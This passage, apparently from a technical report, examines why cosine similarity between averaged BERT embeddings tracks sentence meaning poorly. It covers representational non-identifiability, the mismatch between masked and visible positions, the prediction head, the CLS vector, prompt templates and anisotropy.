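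The theorem assumes that the predictions are exactly equal, which never happens between two real training runs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. Suppose a model's word vectors are equally long and point in different directions, and each context vector points roughly towards its most likely word. We can build a second model by reassigning the directions among the words, so that "coffee" has a different neighbour, and moving each context vector with its word. When the word vectors are very long, both models give nearly all the probability to the same word in each context, so their predictions hardly differ. But contexts that call for "coffee" and contexts that call for "tea" may be close together in one model and far apart in the other, and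 no single matrix maps one model's context vectors to the other's.

If each input in the data has only one right answer, the same construction gives two models with a loss arbitrarily close to zero and quite different representations. This condition nearly holds for BERT's training text, where a passage with a gap usually occurs only once. But BERT's loss stays well above zero because most gaps are hard to fill with certainty. In "She drank a cup of ___", a good model must give both "coffee" and "tea" a substantial probability, which restricts where their vectors can go. The result is more relevant to gaps with a single plausible filler, such as the one after "video".

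Nielsen and colleagues found the effect among classifiers trained on small photographs, some of which performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, locate the trouble in words with probabilities near zero. The training loss hardly notices whether a word has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion, but the score differs by 6.9. If two models agree on the scores themselves, their context vectors must be close to linear transformations of each other. Agreement on probabilities gives only a weak guarantee. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities where the other's are true, and let τ be the lowest probability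 that either model gives to any word. Then the squared distance between the two models' lists of scores is at most

4 (log τ)² / τ × KL

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, τ is at most 1/30,000, so the multiplier is at least 12.7 million. Even at a divergence of 0.01, the bound then allows scores that typically differ by about 2, enough to multiply a word's odds by more than seven. In a real model τ is much lower, so the bound is even looser.

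### The similarity that predictions do fix

We can compare two contexts in a way that no choice of A affects, by comparing their scores. List the scores of all V words in a context, and subtract the average of the list from each. The subtraction removes the constant that the softmax ignores. Multiply the lists for two contexts word by word, and average over the vocabulary:

(1/V) Σ_x [h_c · (w_x − w̄)] [h_c′ · (w_x − w̄)] = h_cᵀ Cov(w) h_c′

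Here w̄ is the average word vector, and Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. When A changes the context vectors, Cov(w) changes to compensate exactly.

At breakfast, the scores of "coffee", "petrol", "milk" and "wine" are 2, −2, 1 and −1. After dinner they are 2, −2, −1 and 1. The dot product of the two lists is 6 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.6 in all three versions of the model.

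The plain dot product of two context vectors agrees with this one, up to a constant factor, only if the word vectors spread equally in every direction. They do in the original toy model, which is why its plain cosine is also 0.6. In the version with A = diag(½, 2), the word vectors spread four times as far along the first axis as along the second. Comparing contexts by their scores therefore gives the first axis sixteen times the weight of the second, while the plain cosine weights both axes equally.

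Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, propose a similar solution for recommender systems, which learn one vector per user and one per item. They suggest reconstructing the predicted table of users and items from the vectors, then taking cosines between its rows.

Park and colleagues arrived at the same matrix by looking for a dot product that puts independent concepts at right angles. Whether a word is French or English, for example, is independent of whether it is male or female, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one such concept tells us little about its value on the other. This leads to their causal inner product, which multiplies two word vectors with the inverse of Cov(w) in between. In *Toward a Flexible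 Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) give the matching transformation for contexts, which multiplies each context vector by the square root of Cov(w). The length of the resulting vector is proportional to the length of the list of centred scores, and the dot product of two such vectors is h_cᵀ Cov(w) h_c′.

There is some evidence that this geometry reflects language. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied it to three large next-word models, using 28 contrasts between languages, such as English against French. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to follow known relationships between languages. The exceptions are better evidence than the near-orthogonality, which proves little by itself. Golechha, Bushnaq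 and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality Park and colleagues report occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't, and Marinov and colleagues accept that this can happen in high-dimensional spaces. All this work is about directions for concepts in next-word models, though, and a geometry that separates French from English needn't rank pairs of English sentences the way people do.

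Predictions fix the score similarity, but it isn't necessarily the right measure of similarity. It counts every vocabulary entry equally, so a rare word fragment has as much influence as "the". Suppose the toy vocabulary also contained "juice", with the same vector as "milk", and "beer", with the same vector as "wine". The context vectors would not change, but the similarity of breakfast and dinner would fall from 0.6 to 0.33, because more words would have different scores in the two contexts.

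Word frequency also tends to make all contexts look alike, because the log p(x) part of each word's score is the same in both contexts.

Whitening the context vectors also gives a similarity that A can't change. It replaces Cov(w) with the inverse of the covariance of the contexts, which gives less weight to directions in which contexts vary a lot. Cain describes it as one way of choosing a geometry. If we add a fourth context to the toy corpus, "The winemaker's van ran out of ___", at (−2, −1), the four contexts average to zero, and their standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening turns breakfast into (1, 1) and dinner into (1, −1), so their cosine is 0, whichever version of the model we start from. Whitening BERT's embeddings raises STS scores, but invariance alone is no reason to prefer this 0 to the 0.6 from the word scores.

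*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) also compares two contexts directly by their predicted probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.44 for breakfast and dinner in every version. For nearby contexts, this divergence behaves like a squared distance that again uses a covariance of the word vectors, but with each word weighted by its probability in that context, so word fragments that are very unlikely in the gap hardly matter.

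### How much of this freedom BERT has

The argument so far treats context vectors and word vectors as free to move together. BERT has three features that restrict them.

The first is that BERT uses the same table of word vectors to feed tokens in and to score words at the output. In models with two separate tables, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026), a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles, so the output table can change independently of the input table. In BERT, transforming the word vectors would also transform the network's input, and the layers above would have to undo the change. They generally can't do that exactly, because the input first goes through a nonlinear normalization, but a large network could probably learn to do it approximately.

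BERT also normalizes each context vector just before scoring. It subtracts the average of the vector's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which on its own would give all context vectors the same length. But it then multiplies each position by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The factors can absorb a stretch along the axes, the kind of transformation in the coffee example.

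The remaining restriction is weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. Among models with identical predictions, it favours those with smaller weights. Steck and colleagues analyse the effect of similar penalties in the simpler case of recommender systems. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item vectors, the vectors can be stretched along the axes without changing the objective, and one such stretch makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, which resembles weight decay, the vectors can only be rotated. Rotation doesn't change cosines, so the cosines are unique.

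In the coffee example, the squared entries of the four context vectors and four word vectors sum to 24 for the original model, 28.5 with A = diag(½, 2) and 73.5 with A = diag(2, ½). The lowest total any A can give is about 17, and the cosine of breakfast and dinner is then 0.33. A separate penalty on this total would therefore lead to a cosine of 0.33, which lies between the 0.6 of the word scores and the 0 of the whitened contexts. This value depends on the balance between the sizes of the context vectors and the word vectors, not directly on what the words mean.

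Steck and colleagues therefore leave open whether the unique cosines are good ones. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers are often regularized differently. BERT, for example, applies weight decay to its word embeddings but not to the learned scaling factors in layer normalization.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is the training rather than the cosine. If training forces the vectors to have length 1, the optimizer can't stretch them, because a stretch would push some of them off the unit sphere. Bouhsine concedes that normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already affected their directions. This applies to the usual way of using BERT, which normalizes the vectors only when computing the cosine.

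The proof of the main claim has a gap, which the coffee example shows. The example's four context vectors all have length √5. Multiplying them by A = diag(½, 2) leaves their lengths unchanged but moves the cosine of breakfast and dinner from 0.6 to −0.6. Equal lengths rule out such a stretch only when there are enough vectors pointing in enough different directions. In 768 dimensions this takes up to 295,296 vectors, and a real training corpus has far more contexts than that, so Bouhsine's conclusion is right for large models. But it establishes only that the cosines are unique, unless the loss contains the cosine itself, as it does in the contrastive methods that Bouhsine recommends.

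The way networks learn may restrict the vectors further. Jiang and colleagues find it surprising that ordinary dot products in language models sometimes reflect meaning reasonably well, since the training objective doesn't single them out. They attribute this to gradient descent, which they say tends towards solutions where independent concepts are nearly at right angles, even though other solutions make the same predictions. If that holds for BERT, its cosines are less arbitrary than the algebra alone would allow.

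One can also object that people use the BERT that Google released, not the whole family of equivalent models, and that the cosines of this one model are fixed. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept this objection but answer that a property of one set of weights may be specific to that training run until someone shows that it is stable across runs. The two nearly equal STS benchmark scores for last-layer averaging very likely come from the same released weights, so they don't show that the similarities are stable across runs.

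But this freedom can't by itself explain why BERT did worse than simpler models. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that word2vec's likelihood also depends only on dot products between two sets of vectors, so it stays the same if one set is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the other by the inverse transpose of that matrix. The same is true of GloVe's loss, and GloVe still beat BERT's last layer.

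## Are the vectors that get averaged the ones that were trained?

The averaged vectors are mostly not the ones that were trained. Masked-word training acts on the context vector h_c, which is usually taken at a mask token and has passed through the prediction head. To make a sentence embedding, people mask nothing, leave out the head and average the vectors of the visible words. Li and colleagues mention that nothing is masked, but they still treat the similarity of two sentence embeddings as a similarity between context vectors. Their argument applies to sentence embeddings only if the two kinds of vector behave alike.

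### What the loss rewards at a visible word

In a 128-token training sequence, BERT does not have to predict anything at about 109 positions. The loss covers the other 19 or so, and only about two of those keep their original token in the input.

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023), a paper on reading predictions from a transformer's earlier layers, notes that when BERT fills gaps, it always predicts from the vector of the same input token, the mask marker. Apart from its position, a mask vector starts out identical in every sentence, so anything else it ends up containing must come from the surrounding words. A visible word's vector starts out as that word's own entry in the embedding table.

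Nothing in the input distinguishes the two chosen positions that still show their word from the 109 that the loss ignores. Devlin and colleagues rely on this to make the network keep a contextual vector for every token. But we can work out how much context the loss really calls for. Suppose a chosen position shows the word y. Either the procedure left y in place, or it removed some other word and happened to draw y from the V vocabulary entries. The procedure does each equally often, so the chance that y is the original word is very nearly

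p(y | c) / (p(y | c) + 1/V)

where p(y | c) is the probability of y given the rest of the text. Say the context gives "hairy" a probability of 0.001 in "my dog is hairy". With 30,000 vocabulary entries, the chance that "hairy" is the original word is then 97%. If "apple" has a probability of one in a million in the same place, the chance for "apple" is 3%. The best prediction at a visible word is therefore to repeat it, unless the context makes it less likely than one in 30,000. This takes some sense of context, but far less than filling a blank does.

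In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) describe the training signal at visible words as scarce even under BERT's procedure. They cite later work that performed well with a mask marker at every position chosen for prediction. In a model trained that way, the loss never applies directly to a visible word's vector.

The masked-word loss does affect the vectors of unchosen words indirectly. In every layer, the masked positions draw on the vectors of the words around them, so a visible word's vector has to be useful to its neighbours up to layer eleven. Layer twelve is the last, so an unchosen word's vector there has no effect on the loss, and its value is a by-product of weights that training tuned for other positions. This may partly explain why averaging the last two layers works so much better than averaging the last one alone.

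### Copying, layer by layer

If the best prediction at a visible word is the word itself, the top layers should hold a lot of information about which word that is. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) found this pattern in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer networks of the same design on the same English text to translate, predict the next word or predict masked words. At each layer, they sorted the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token. In the next-word model, this information declined from the bottom layers to the top. In the masked model, run with nothing masked, it declined at first and then rose again in the top two layers.

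A different test gave a curve of the same shape. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the words most easily confused with it, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is", and counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They also measured how much the adjacent words affect which vectors are close. In the masked model, this effect peaked at the second layer and then fell. Information about a word's grammatical role also faded towards the top layers.

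The top layers rebuild the word that the model predicts. At positions where a random word had replaced the original, the vectors held progressively less information about the random word and more about the original in deeper layers. At an ordinary visible position, the predicted word is the visible word, so rebuilding the prediction amounts to copying.

These were small models trained on sentences from translation data, and the released BERT could differ. Some indirect evidence on BERT itself comes from speech recognition. *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used BERT's word probabilities to help choose among 50 candidate transcripts of each recording. Masking each word before scoring it reduced a recognizer's word error rate from 4.31% to 3.97%. Leaving the words visible reduced it only to 4.28%, and did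 not reduce it at all on noisier recordings. Copying would produce this result, because a network that repeats its input gives a high probability to the words of every candidate, right or wrong.

### Wording and meaning

If each vector mostly records which word stands at its position, the average mostly records which words the sentence contains. In the extreme case, each token has the same vector in every sentence, all vectors have the same length, and the vectors of different tokens are at right angles. If two sentences have equal length and no repeated words, the cosine between their averages is then the share of tokens they have in common. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" each have six tokens, counting the two markers, and share five, so their cosine is 0.83. "We enjoyed eating here" is much closer in meaning to the first sentence, but shares only the markers with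 it, so their cosine is 0.33.

BERT shows a milder form of the same tendency. On the pairs that Li and colleagues compared with edit distance, BERT's cosines have a correlation of 59.30 with the human ratings and −50.49 with edit distance, which is negative because more edits go with less similarity. The cosines therefore follow the wording nearly as closely as the meaning. The effect is especially strong for pairs at most four edits apart, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning.

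This doesn't show that copying is the cause. Sentences that share words tend to have similar averages whichever word vectors are used, and Li and colleagues give no comparable figure for GloVe. They also fitted an invertible transformation to BERT's sentence vectors without changing the network. Afterwards, the correlation between similarity scores and edit distance was −28.01, close to the −24.61 for human ratings, and the scores' correlation with the ratings was 74.09. An invertible transformation adds no information about a particular sentence, so the averages must already have held much more than wording.

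### Masking each word in turn

To test directly whether the mismatch between masked and visible positions matters, one can run a sentence through BERT once for every word, masking a different word each time, and average the vectors at the masks. The resulting sentence embedding comes entirely from the kind of position that BERT trained on. Shin and colleagues compared it with the usual average on the STS benchmark's test set and on SICK, using both BERT and their own three-layer masked model. Their scores are Pearson correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the Spearman scores from other papers.

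| Model and vectors averaged | STS benchmark | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, nothing masked | 47.91 | 61.18 |
| BERT, each word masked in turn | 54.22 | 64.31 |
| Small masked model, nothing masked | 36.51 | 53.79 |
| Small masked model, each word masked in turn | 50.76 | 58.98 |
| T-TA, nothing masked | 62.27 | 69.49 |

Masking helps every time, by six points for BERT on the STS benchmark and by fourteen for the small model. The 2019 gap between BERT's last layer and GloVe was almost twelve points, so if the Spearman scores behave similarly, the choice of position accounts for perhaps half of it. But BERT with masking still scores below averaged word2vec vectors, which get 56.5 on the same test. (Averaged GloVe gets only 40.6 here, far below its Spearman score in the 2019 comparison, so which baseline BERT loses to depends on the measure and perhaps on how the words were averaged.)

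The last row of the table is Shin and colleagues' own design, a three-layer network called T-TA. It blocks every position from using its own word in any layer, so it can predict all the words of an intact sentence in one run. The vectors it averages are the same ones it is trained to predict words from. It beats BERT by a wide margin with a quarter of the layers and less training text. Its lead over the small masked model, which has the same number of parameters, is harder to interpret because two other differences could help. T-TA learns from every word of a sentence instead of 15% of them, and each of its layers draws on the plain word vectors again instead of the output of the layer below.

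Masking each word in turn removes much of the speed that makes sentence embeddings attractive. For a 20-word sentence, the small masked model took about 125 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while T-TA took about 10.

### The prediction head

The vectors in all these averages come from before the prediction head. In the code that Google released with BERT, the head multiplies the last-layer vector by a learned 768-by-768 matrix, adds an offset, applies a nonlinear function and normalizes the result. BERT then computes the dot products of this result with the word vectors. Most users discard the head after pretraining.

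So even if training does pull together the vectors of contexts that call for the same word, it pulls on the vectors that come out of the head. The last-layer vectors can have quite different cosines. Write t for a last-layer vector, M for the head's matrix and b for its offset, so that the head starts by computing Mt + b. Now stretch every last-layer vector along the axes with a diagonal matrix D and add the same vector v to all of them. The head can compensate exactly:

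(MD⁻¹)(Dt + v) + (b − MD⁻¹v) = Mt + b

Layer twelve can easily produce Dt + v because it ends by multiplying each of the 768 numbers by a learned factor and adding a learned offset. The small layer that reads the CLS vector for the next-sentence task can compensate in the same way. Every prediction stays the same, and the word vectors don't have to change. The shared table of word vectors limits how far the scored vectors can change, but it doesn't prevent this change to the last layer.

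So the stretch that changed the cosine of the breakfast and dinner contexts from 0.6 to −0.6 is possible here too. Even without stretching, adding v = (10, 0) to the two vectors, (2, 1) and (2, −1), raises their cosine from 0.6 to 0.99. BERT's weight decay skips offsets, so neither the loss nor that penalty depends on v, and a large v alone is enough to make every pair of sentences look alike.

The algebra shows only what the head allows. Training could still produce last-layer vectors with sensible cosine similarities, and it seems to do so at mask positions, since Shin and colleagues' scores with masking were also computed from vectors taken before the head.

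### The CLS vector

Unlike the vectors for ordinary tokens, the last-layer CLS vector is trained only through the next-sentence task, because BERT never has to predict the CLS token. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that builds BERT's training examples in code, excludes special tokens from the positions that can be chosen for prediction.

In next sentence prediction, the model uses the CLS vector to predict whether the second of two texts follows the first. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, "he bought a gallon of milk" follows "the man went to the store", but a sentence about penguins being flightless birds does not, and the change of topic is enough to tell. The loss allows a matching pair about shopping and a matching pair about penguins to have identical CLS vectors, because the answer is yes for both. When people embed a single sentence, there is no second text, so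 the relation that the CLS vector was trained to encode is absent.

The CLS vector's poor results in the 2019 tests are therefore unsurprising. Shin and colleagues' Pearson score for it on the STS benchmark was similarly low, at 17.18. Their score for it on the development set was 29.16, compared with 59.17 for the average of all the token vectors.

RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 successor to BERT, dropped the next-sentence task and trains only on predicting masked words. Its equivalent of the CLS marker still passes information to other positions in the lower layers, but the marker's last-layer vector doesn't affect the loss. Until either model is fine-tuned for classification, which trains that vector for the task, there's little reason to expect the vector to be useful.

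### Dimensions that only the mask marker uses

The mismatch may also have a lasting effect on the space that the vectors occupy. Meng and colleagues ran a 12-layer RoBERTa on 5 million tokens of held-out text, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once with none. For each layer they computed the effective rank of the resulting vectors, which is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the variance:

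smallest k such that (σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + … + σ_768²) ≥ 0.9

Here σ_i is the i-th largest singular value of the table of vectors, which measures how far the vectors extend in their i-th strongest direction. If there were only four directions, with squared singular values of 60, 25, 10 and 5, the first two would account for 85% of the total and the first three for 95%, so the effective rank would be 3.

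In nearly every layer, the effective rank was lower without mask markers, and the gap widened towards the top layers. The effective rank of the mask vectors alone grew from layer to layer. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model uses some dimensions only for mask markers, so these dimensions go unused when the input consists of real words. BERT's own mixture of masks, random words and unchanged words also produced a notable gap.

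They also give a proof that this has to happen. Mask markers start with nearly the same vector everywhere, but by the last layer their vectors have to reproduce a table of word probabilities of very high rank, so they must spread over many directions across the layers. Attention only mixes vectors. If the mask vectors never left the space spanned by the real words' vectors, then in the proof repeated mixing would drive all the vectors towards a single one, which could not produce the predictions. So at some layer the mask vectors must use directions that the real words do not.

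The measurements are better evidence than the proof, which leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer and the residual connections. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, which does much to stop the vectors from collapsing in real transformers. The proof's main bound also doesn't guarantee that the remaining differences between vectors shrink unless they are small enough to begin with.

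To fix this, Meng and colleagues built MAE-LM, which gives its 12-layer encoder only the visible words, each with its original position number. A four-layer decoder then takes the encoder's output, puts mask markers back at the missing positions and predicts the missing words. They discard the decoder after pretraining. The encoder never receives a mask marker, in training or in use, and the gap in effective rank closes.

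After fine-tuning, MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 85.2 for a RoBERTa trained on the same text. On a question-answering test, it got 81.1% of answers exactly right, against RoBERTa's 78.3%. The decoder alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding it while keeping the mask markers in the encoder gave a GLUE average of 85.1. Filling the gaps with random real words, which avoids the idle dimensions but corrupts the context, also gave 85.1. The model did worse as more mask markers were let back into the encoder.

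None of these results measure cosine similarity between sentence embeddings from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. MAE-LM scores 90.9 on the STS benchmark and BERT scores 89.5, but both scores come after fine-tuning. It also isn't obvious that idle dimensions would hurt cosine similarity much, since GloVe vectors often have only 300 dimensions and their averages beat BERT's last layer in 2019. Representation deficiency is a real drawback of the mask token, but there is little reason so far to think it causes BERT's poor STS scores without fine-tuning.

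### Giving the model a gap to fill

*PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the mask marker to get a sentence embedding. The method places the sentence in a template that ends with the marker, such as `This sentence: "Two boys are playing a video game." means [MASK]`. It then runs BERT once, with the weights Google released, and takes the last-layer vector at the marker as the embedding. To predict the missing word well, BERT has to gather something about the whole sentence at that position, and its training scored predictions at positions like this one.

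They built the template step by step and kept whatever raised the Spearman correlation on the STS benchmark's development set. In the table, S stands for the sentence.

| Template | Score |
|---|---|
| S ___. | 39.34 |
| S is ___. | 47.26 |
| S mean ___. | 53.94 |
| S means ___. | 63.56 |
| This S means ___. | 64.19 |
| This sentence of S means ___. | 68.97 |
| This sentence of "S" means ___. | 70.19 |
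| This sentence: "S" means ___. | 73.44 |

The first row shows that a mask vector is not automatically a good sentence embedding. With a bare gap after the sentence, BERT only has to predict a word that could come next, and the score is lower than plain averaging usually gets. The last row uses the same network and the same kind of position but scores 34 points higher, so the information needed to fill the gap evidently matters a great deal. This fits the results from masking each word in turn, where moving to masked positions gained BERT only six points. Predicting one ordinary word requires only the information relevant to that word, while filling in "means ___" requires something about the whole sentence.

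The best template scored 70.60 on the benchmark's test set, while averaging the last layer scored 47.29. Their averages over all seven test sets were 67.85 and 52.57, and the template beat averaged GloVe vectors on every set. BERT as Google released it can therefore rank sentence pairs fairly well by meaning, but it does so much less well with the usual method of averaging the last layer.

Jiang and colleagues used human ratings to choose the template, so the method is not quite unsupervised, and 73.44 is its score on the same pairs they used to choose it. The drop to 70.60 on the test set is small. But the STS benchmark took its pairs from the yearly competitions, so the STS 2012 to 2016 sets are not independent checks either. The SICK pairs come from a different source, and there the template's lead over the last-layer average is smaller, at 67.16 against 58.22.

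The scores also depend on details that should hardly matter. Changing "mean" to "means" raises the score by almost ten points. Jiang and colleagues had another language model write 500 templates from dictionary definitions, and the best reached only 64.75. Prompting can fail completely with a different kind of gap, where the prompt covers both sentences of a pair and the model's choice of filler has to express how similar they are. RoBERTa scores −3.2 on the STS benchmark this way, according to results in Meng and colleagues' paper.

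The words that BERT predicts in the gap give some idea of what the vector contains. For "the man is playing the guitar", the five most likely are "guitar", "song", "music", "guitarist" and "bass". For "I am not happy", the most likely is "happy", followed by "happiness" and "sad". These words reflect the topic, and opposites appear close together, as the antonym problem would suggest. The vector itself works better than the predicted words. When Jiang and colleagues instead averaged the word vectors of the 200 most likely predictions, weighted by probability, the mean score over the seven sets fell from 67.85 to 56.19.

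With the template, the network computes a new vector, so the template's success shows that BERT's weights can produce a usable summary of a sentence, but not that the ordinary averages already contain one. The transformation that Li and colleagues fitted to the averages is better evidence that they do, because it raised the scores without any new input to the network.

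## Is the narrow cone of vectors to blame?

The narrow cone probably doesn't cause BERT's low scores, although corrections designed to remove it do raise them. Both findings can be true if a shift shared by all the vectors does little harm, while differences unrelated to meaning, along a few directions, do a lot. Several papers nevertheless treat the findings as contradictory.

Li and colleagues proposed that BERT's vectors hold the meaning of sentences but crowd into a narrow cone of directions, so the cosine between two vectors is a misleading measure of how similar their meanings are.

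### Measuring the cone

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly over all directions, and anisotropic if it doesn't. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between different members of the set. For n sentence embeddings s_1 to s_n it is

A = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(s_i, s_j)

Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so A is close to 0 for an isotropic set. For vectors in a narrow cone, A is close to 1.

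Jiang and colleagues computed A from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. For averages of the last layer, A was 0.49 in uncased BERT, which lowercases all text, 0.75 in cased BERT, and 0.96 in RoBERTa.

Averaging token vectors into a sentence vector makes the cone narrower. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno (2022), in *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not Being Semantic?*, found an average cosine of only about 0.2 between individual tokens in the last layer of uncased BERT. Suppose every token vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part with squared length 0.2 and an individual part with squared length 0.8. If we average 12 tokens whose individual parts are unrelated, the squared length of the shared part stays at 0.2 and that of the individual part shrinks to 0.8/12, or about 0.067. The cosine between two such averages is about 0.2/0.267, or 0.75. The real figure is lower, probably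 because tokens in the same sentence share some context, which averaging preserves. Papers that measure tokens can therefore report a wider cone than papers that measure sentences, even for the same model.

The average cosine A also misses some kinds of uneven spread. If we scale all the vectors to length 1, then for large n, A is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. So A measures only how far the set lies to one side of the origin. If half the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), A is about 0, even though they all lie on one line.

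Researchers measure the narrowness of the cone in other ways, such as by the share of variance in the strongest few directions. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) splits the average cosine into the contributions of individual coordinates. In the eighth layer of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, sentence embeddings had an average cosine of 0.92, and a single coordinate contributed 0.77 of it. A narrow cone can therefore come mostly from one coordinate whose value is large and nearly the same in every sentence.

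### Where the cone comes from

The oldest explanation concerns the vectors of rare words. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, analyse how the softmax loss moves a word vector w_x. In a context c where x is the correct word, the step that reduces the loss fastest is (1 − p(x | c)) h_c, towards the context vector h_c. In every other context, the step is −p(x | c) h_c, away from h_c. More than 90% of the words in their English–German translation data have a frequency below 0.001. These words are incorrect in almost every context, so training pushes them all away from nearly the same context vectors, and their own vectors end up in nearly the same place.

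This works only if the pushes don't cancel. Gao and colleagues first consider a word that never occurs in the text, with everything else held fixed. Suppose the only two context vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A word vector that points along (−1, 0) has a negative product with both, and making it longer keeps lowering the word's probability, so the best vector is infinitely long. If we add a third context vector at (−1, 0), no direction has a negative product with all three. In general, such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the context vectors (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not contain the origin.

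Gao and colleagues find that this condition almost always holds in networks with layer normalization. One can see why from the arithmetic. With learned factors g_i and offsets b_i, a normalized vector has the form h_i = g_i z_i + b_i, where the numbers z_i sum to zero. It follows that

Σ_i h_i / g_i = Σ_i b_i / g_i

The right-hand side is the same for every context, so all the context vectors lie in one hyperplane, which does not pass through the origin unless the sum is exactly 0. BERT normalizes its context vectors just before scoring, so the condition should hold for BERT too.

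A further theorem extends the result from words that never occur to words that occur rarely. If a word's sentences make up a small enough share of the training text, its best vector stays close to the one it would have if it never occurred. Consistent with this, almost all pairs of word vectors in a trained translation model had a positive cosine, while word2vec's vectors were spread around the origin. Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between word vectors to the loss as a penalty, which lowered a language model's perplexity on a standard test by 2.0 points and improved translation by about one point of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

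The theory concerns word vectors, but sentence embeddings are averages of context vectors. Li and colleagues assume that if the word vectors have a misleading property, the context vectors will have it too, because both are in the same space. That is doubtful, since the last-layer vectors pass through the prediction head before they are compared with the word vectors. The measurements by Jiang and colleagues don't support the assumption either. When they averaged the word vectors of each sentence's tokens, without running the network, uncased BERT had an average cosine of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for its last layer. For RoBERTa, the word vectors had the lower average, 0.57 compared with 0.96 for the last layer.

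In recent models, word vectors often cluster only slightly in one direction. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input tables of six such models and found average cosines from 0.01 to 0.45. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B, which use separate tables for input and output, have the lowest values, 0.01 and 0.02. Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and the small SmolLM2-135M, which use one table for both, as BERT does, have values of 0.06, 0.13 and 0.45. This fits the account by Gao and colleagues, in which the pushes come from the output side, but the models also differ in size and training data.

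Rare words can't fully explain the cone, because networks without a vocabulary of words have cones too. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, examined character- and byte-level language models, speech models and image models. Every character-level model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that worked only with characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic than those that predicted words. In the speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were close to isotropic.

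Godey and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism causes the narrow cone. In attention, the dot product of a query vector and a key vector determines how much one token draws on another. They took one layer of BERT with its random starting weights and added the same vector to all its inputs. As this vector grew longer, attention became sharper, meaning that each token drew mainly on a few others. During the training of a real BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while attention became sharper. Training may therefore produce a shared shift because the shift makes sharp attention easier.

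This is good evidence that word frequency isn't necessary for a cone. But "inherent" is too strong, because one of their image Transformers, MiT, was nearly isotropic and another, ViT, had a low average cosine in every layer.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also considers word frequency, but focuses on how training unfolds. It models the vectors near any point as lying close to a curved surface. If the vectors stay within a small distance t of the point, their displacement along the surface is of order t, while their displacement off it, which comes from the curvature, is only of order t². The training signal to a layer is proportional to the layer's input, so it is also weaker in directions off the surface, by a factor of about t. Training then strengthens the directions along the surface, later layers come to rely on them, and the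 next training steps strengthen them again. Frequent words should matter most in this process because their vectors stay closest to a fixed point.

In next-word models, the vectors of frequent words did move less between training checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the logarithm of a word's frequency and its distance from its average position. Bernas and colleagues also found that the training signal was often ten or more times stronger in the strongest directions of a layer's vectors, measured early in training, than in an equal number of other directions. This is partly arithmetic, since a signal proportional to the input must be strong where the input varies most. The effect was weaker in EuroBERT, which learns from masked words as BERT does. The correlation with frequency was −0.2 and 0.1 in its two sizes, so the account has the least support for the kind of model this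 report is about.

### Mapping the vectors to a Gaussian

The most direct way to test whether the cone does harm is to remove it and see how the scores change. Li and colleagues did this with a normalizing flow, a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. Each step of their flow splits a vector into two parts, leaves the first unchanged and adds a learned function of the first part to the second. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so a stack of these steps can also be undone.

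The flow turns BERT's sentence embedding u into a new vector z. Training adjusts the flow to maximize

log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂u|

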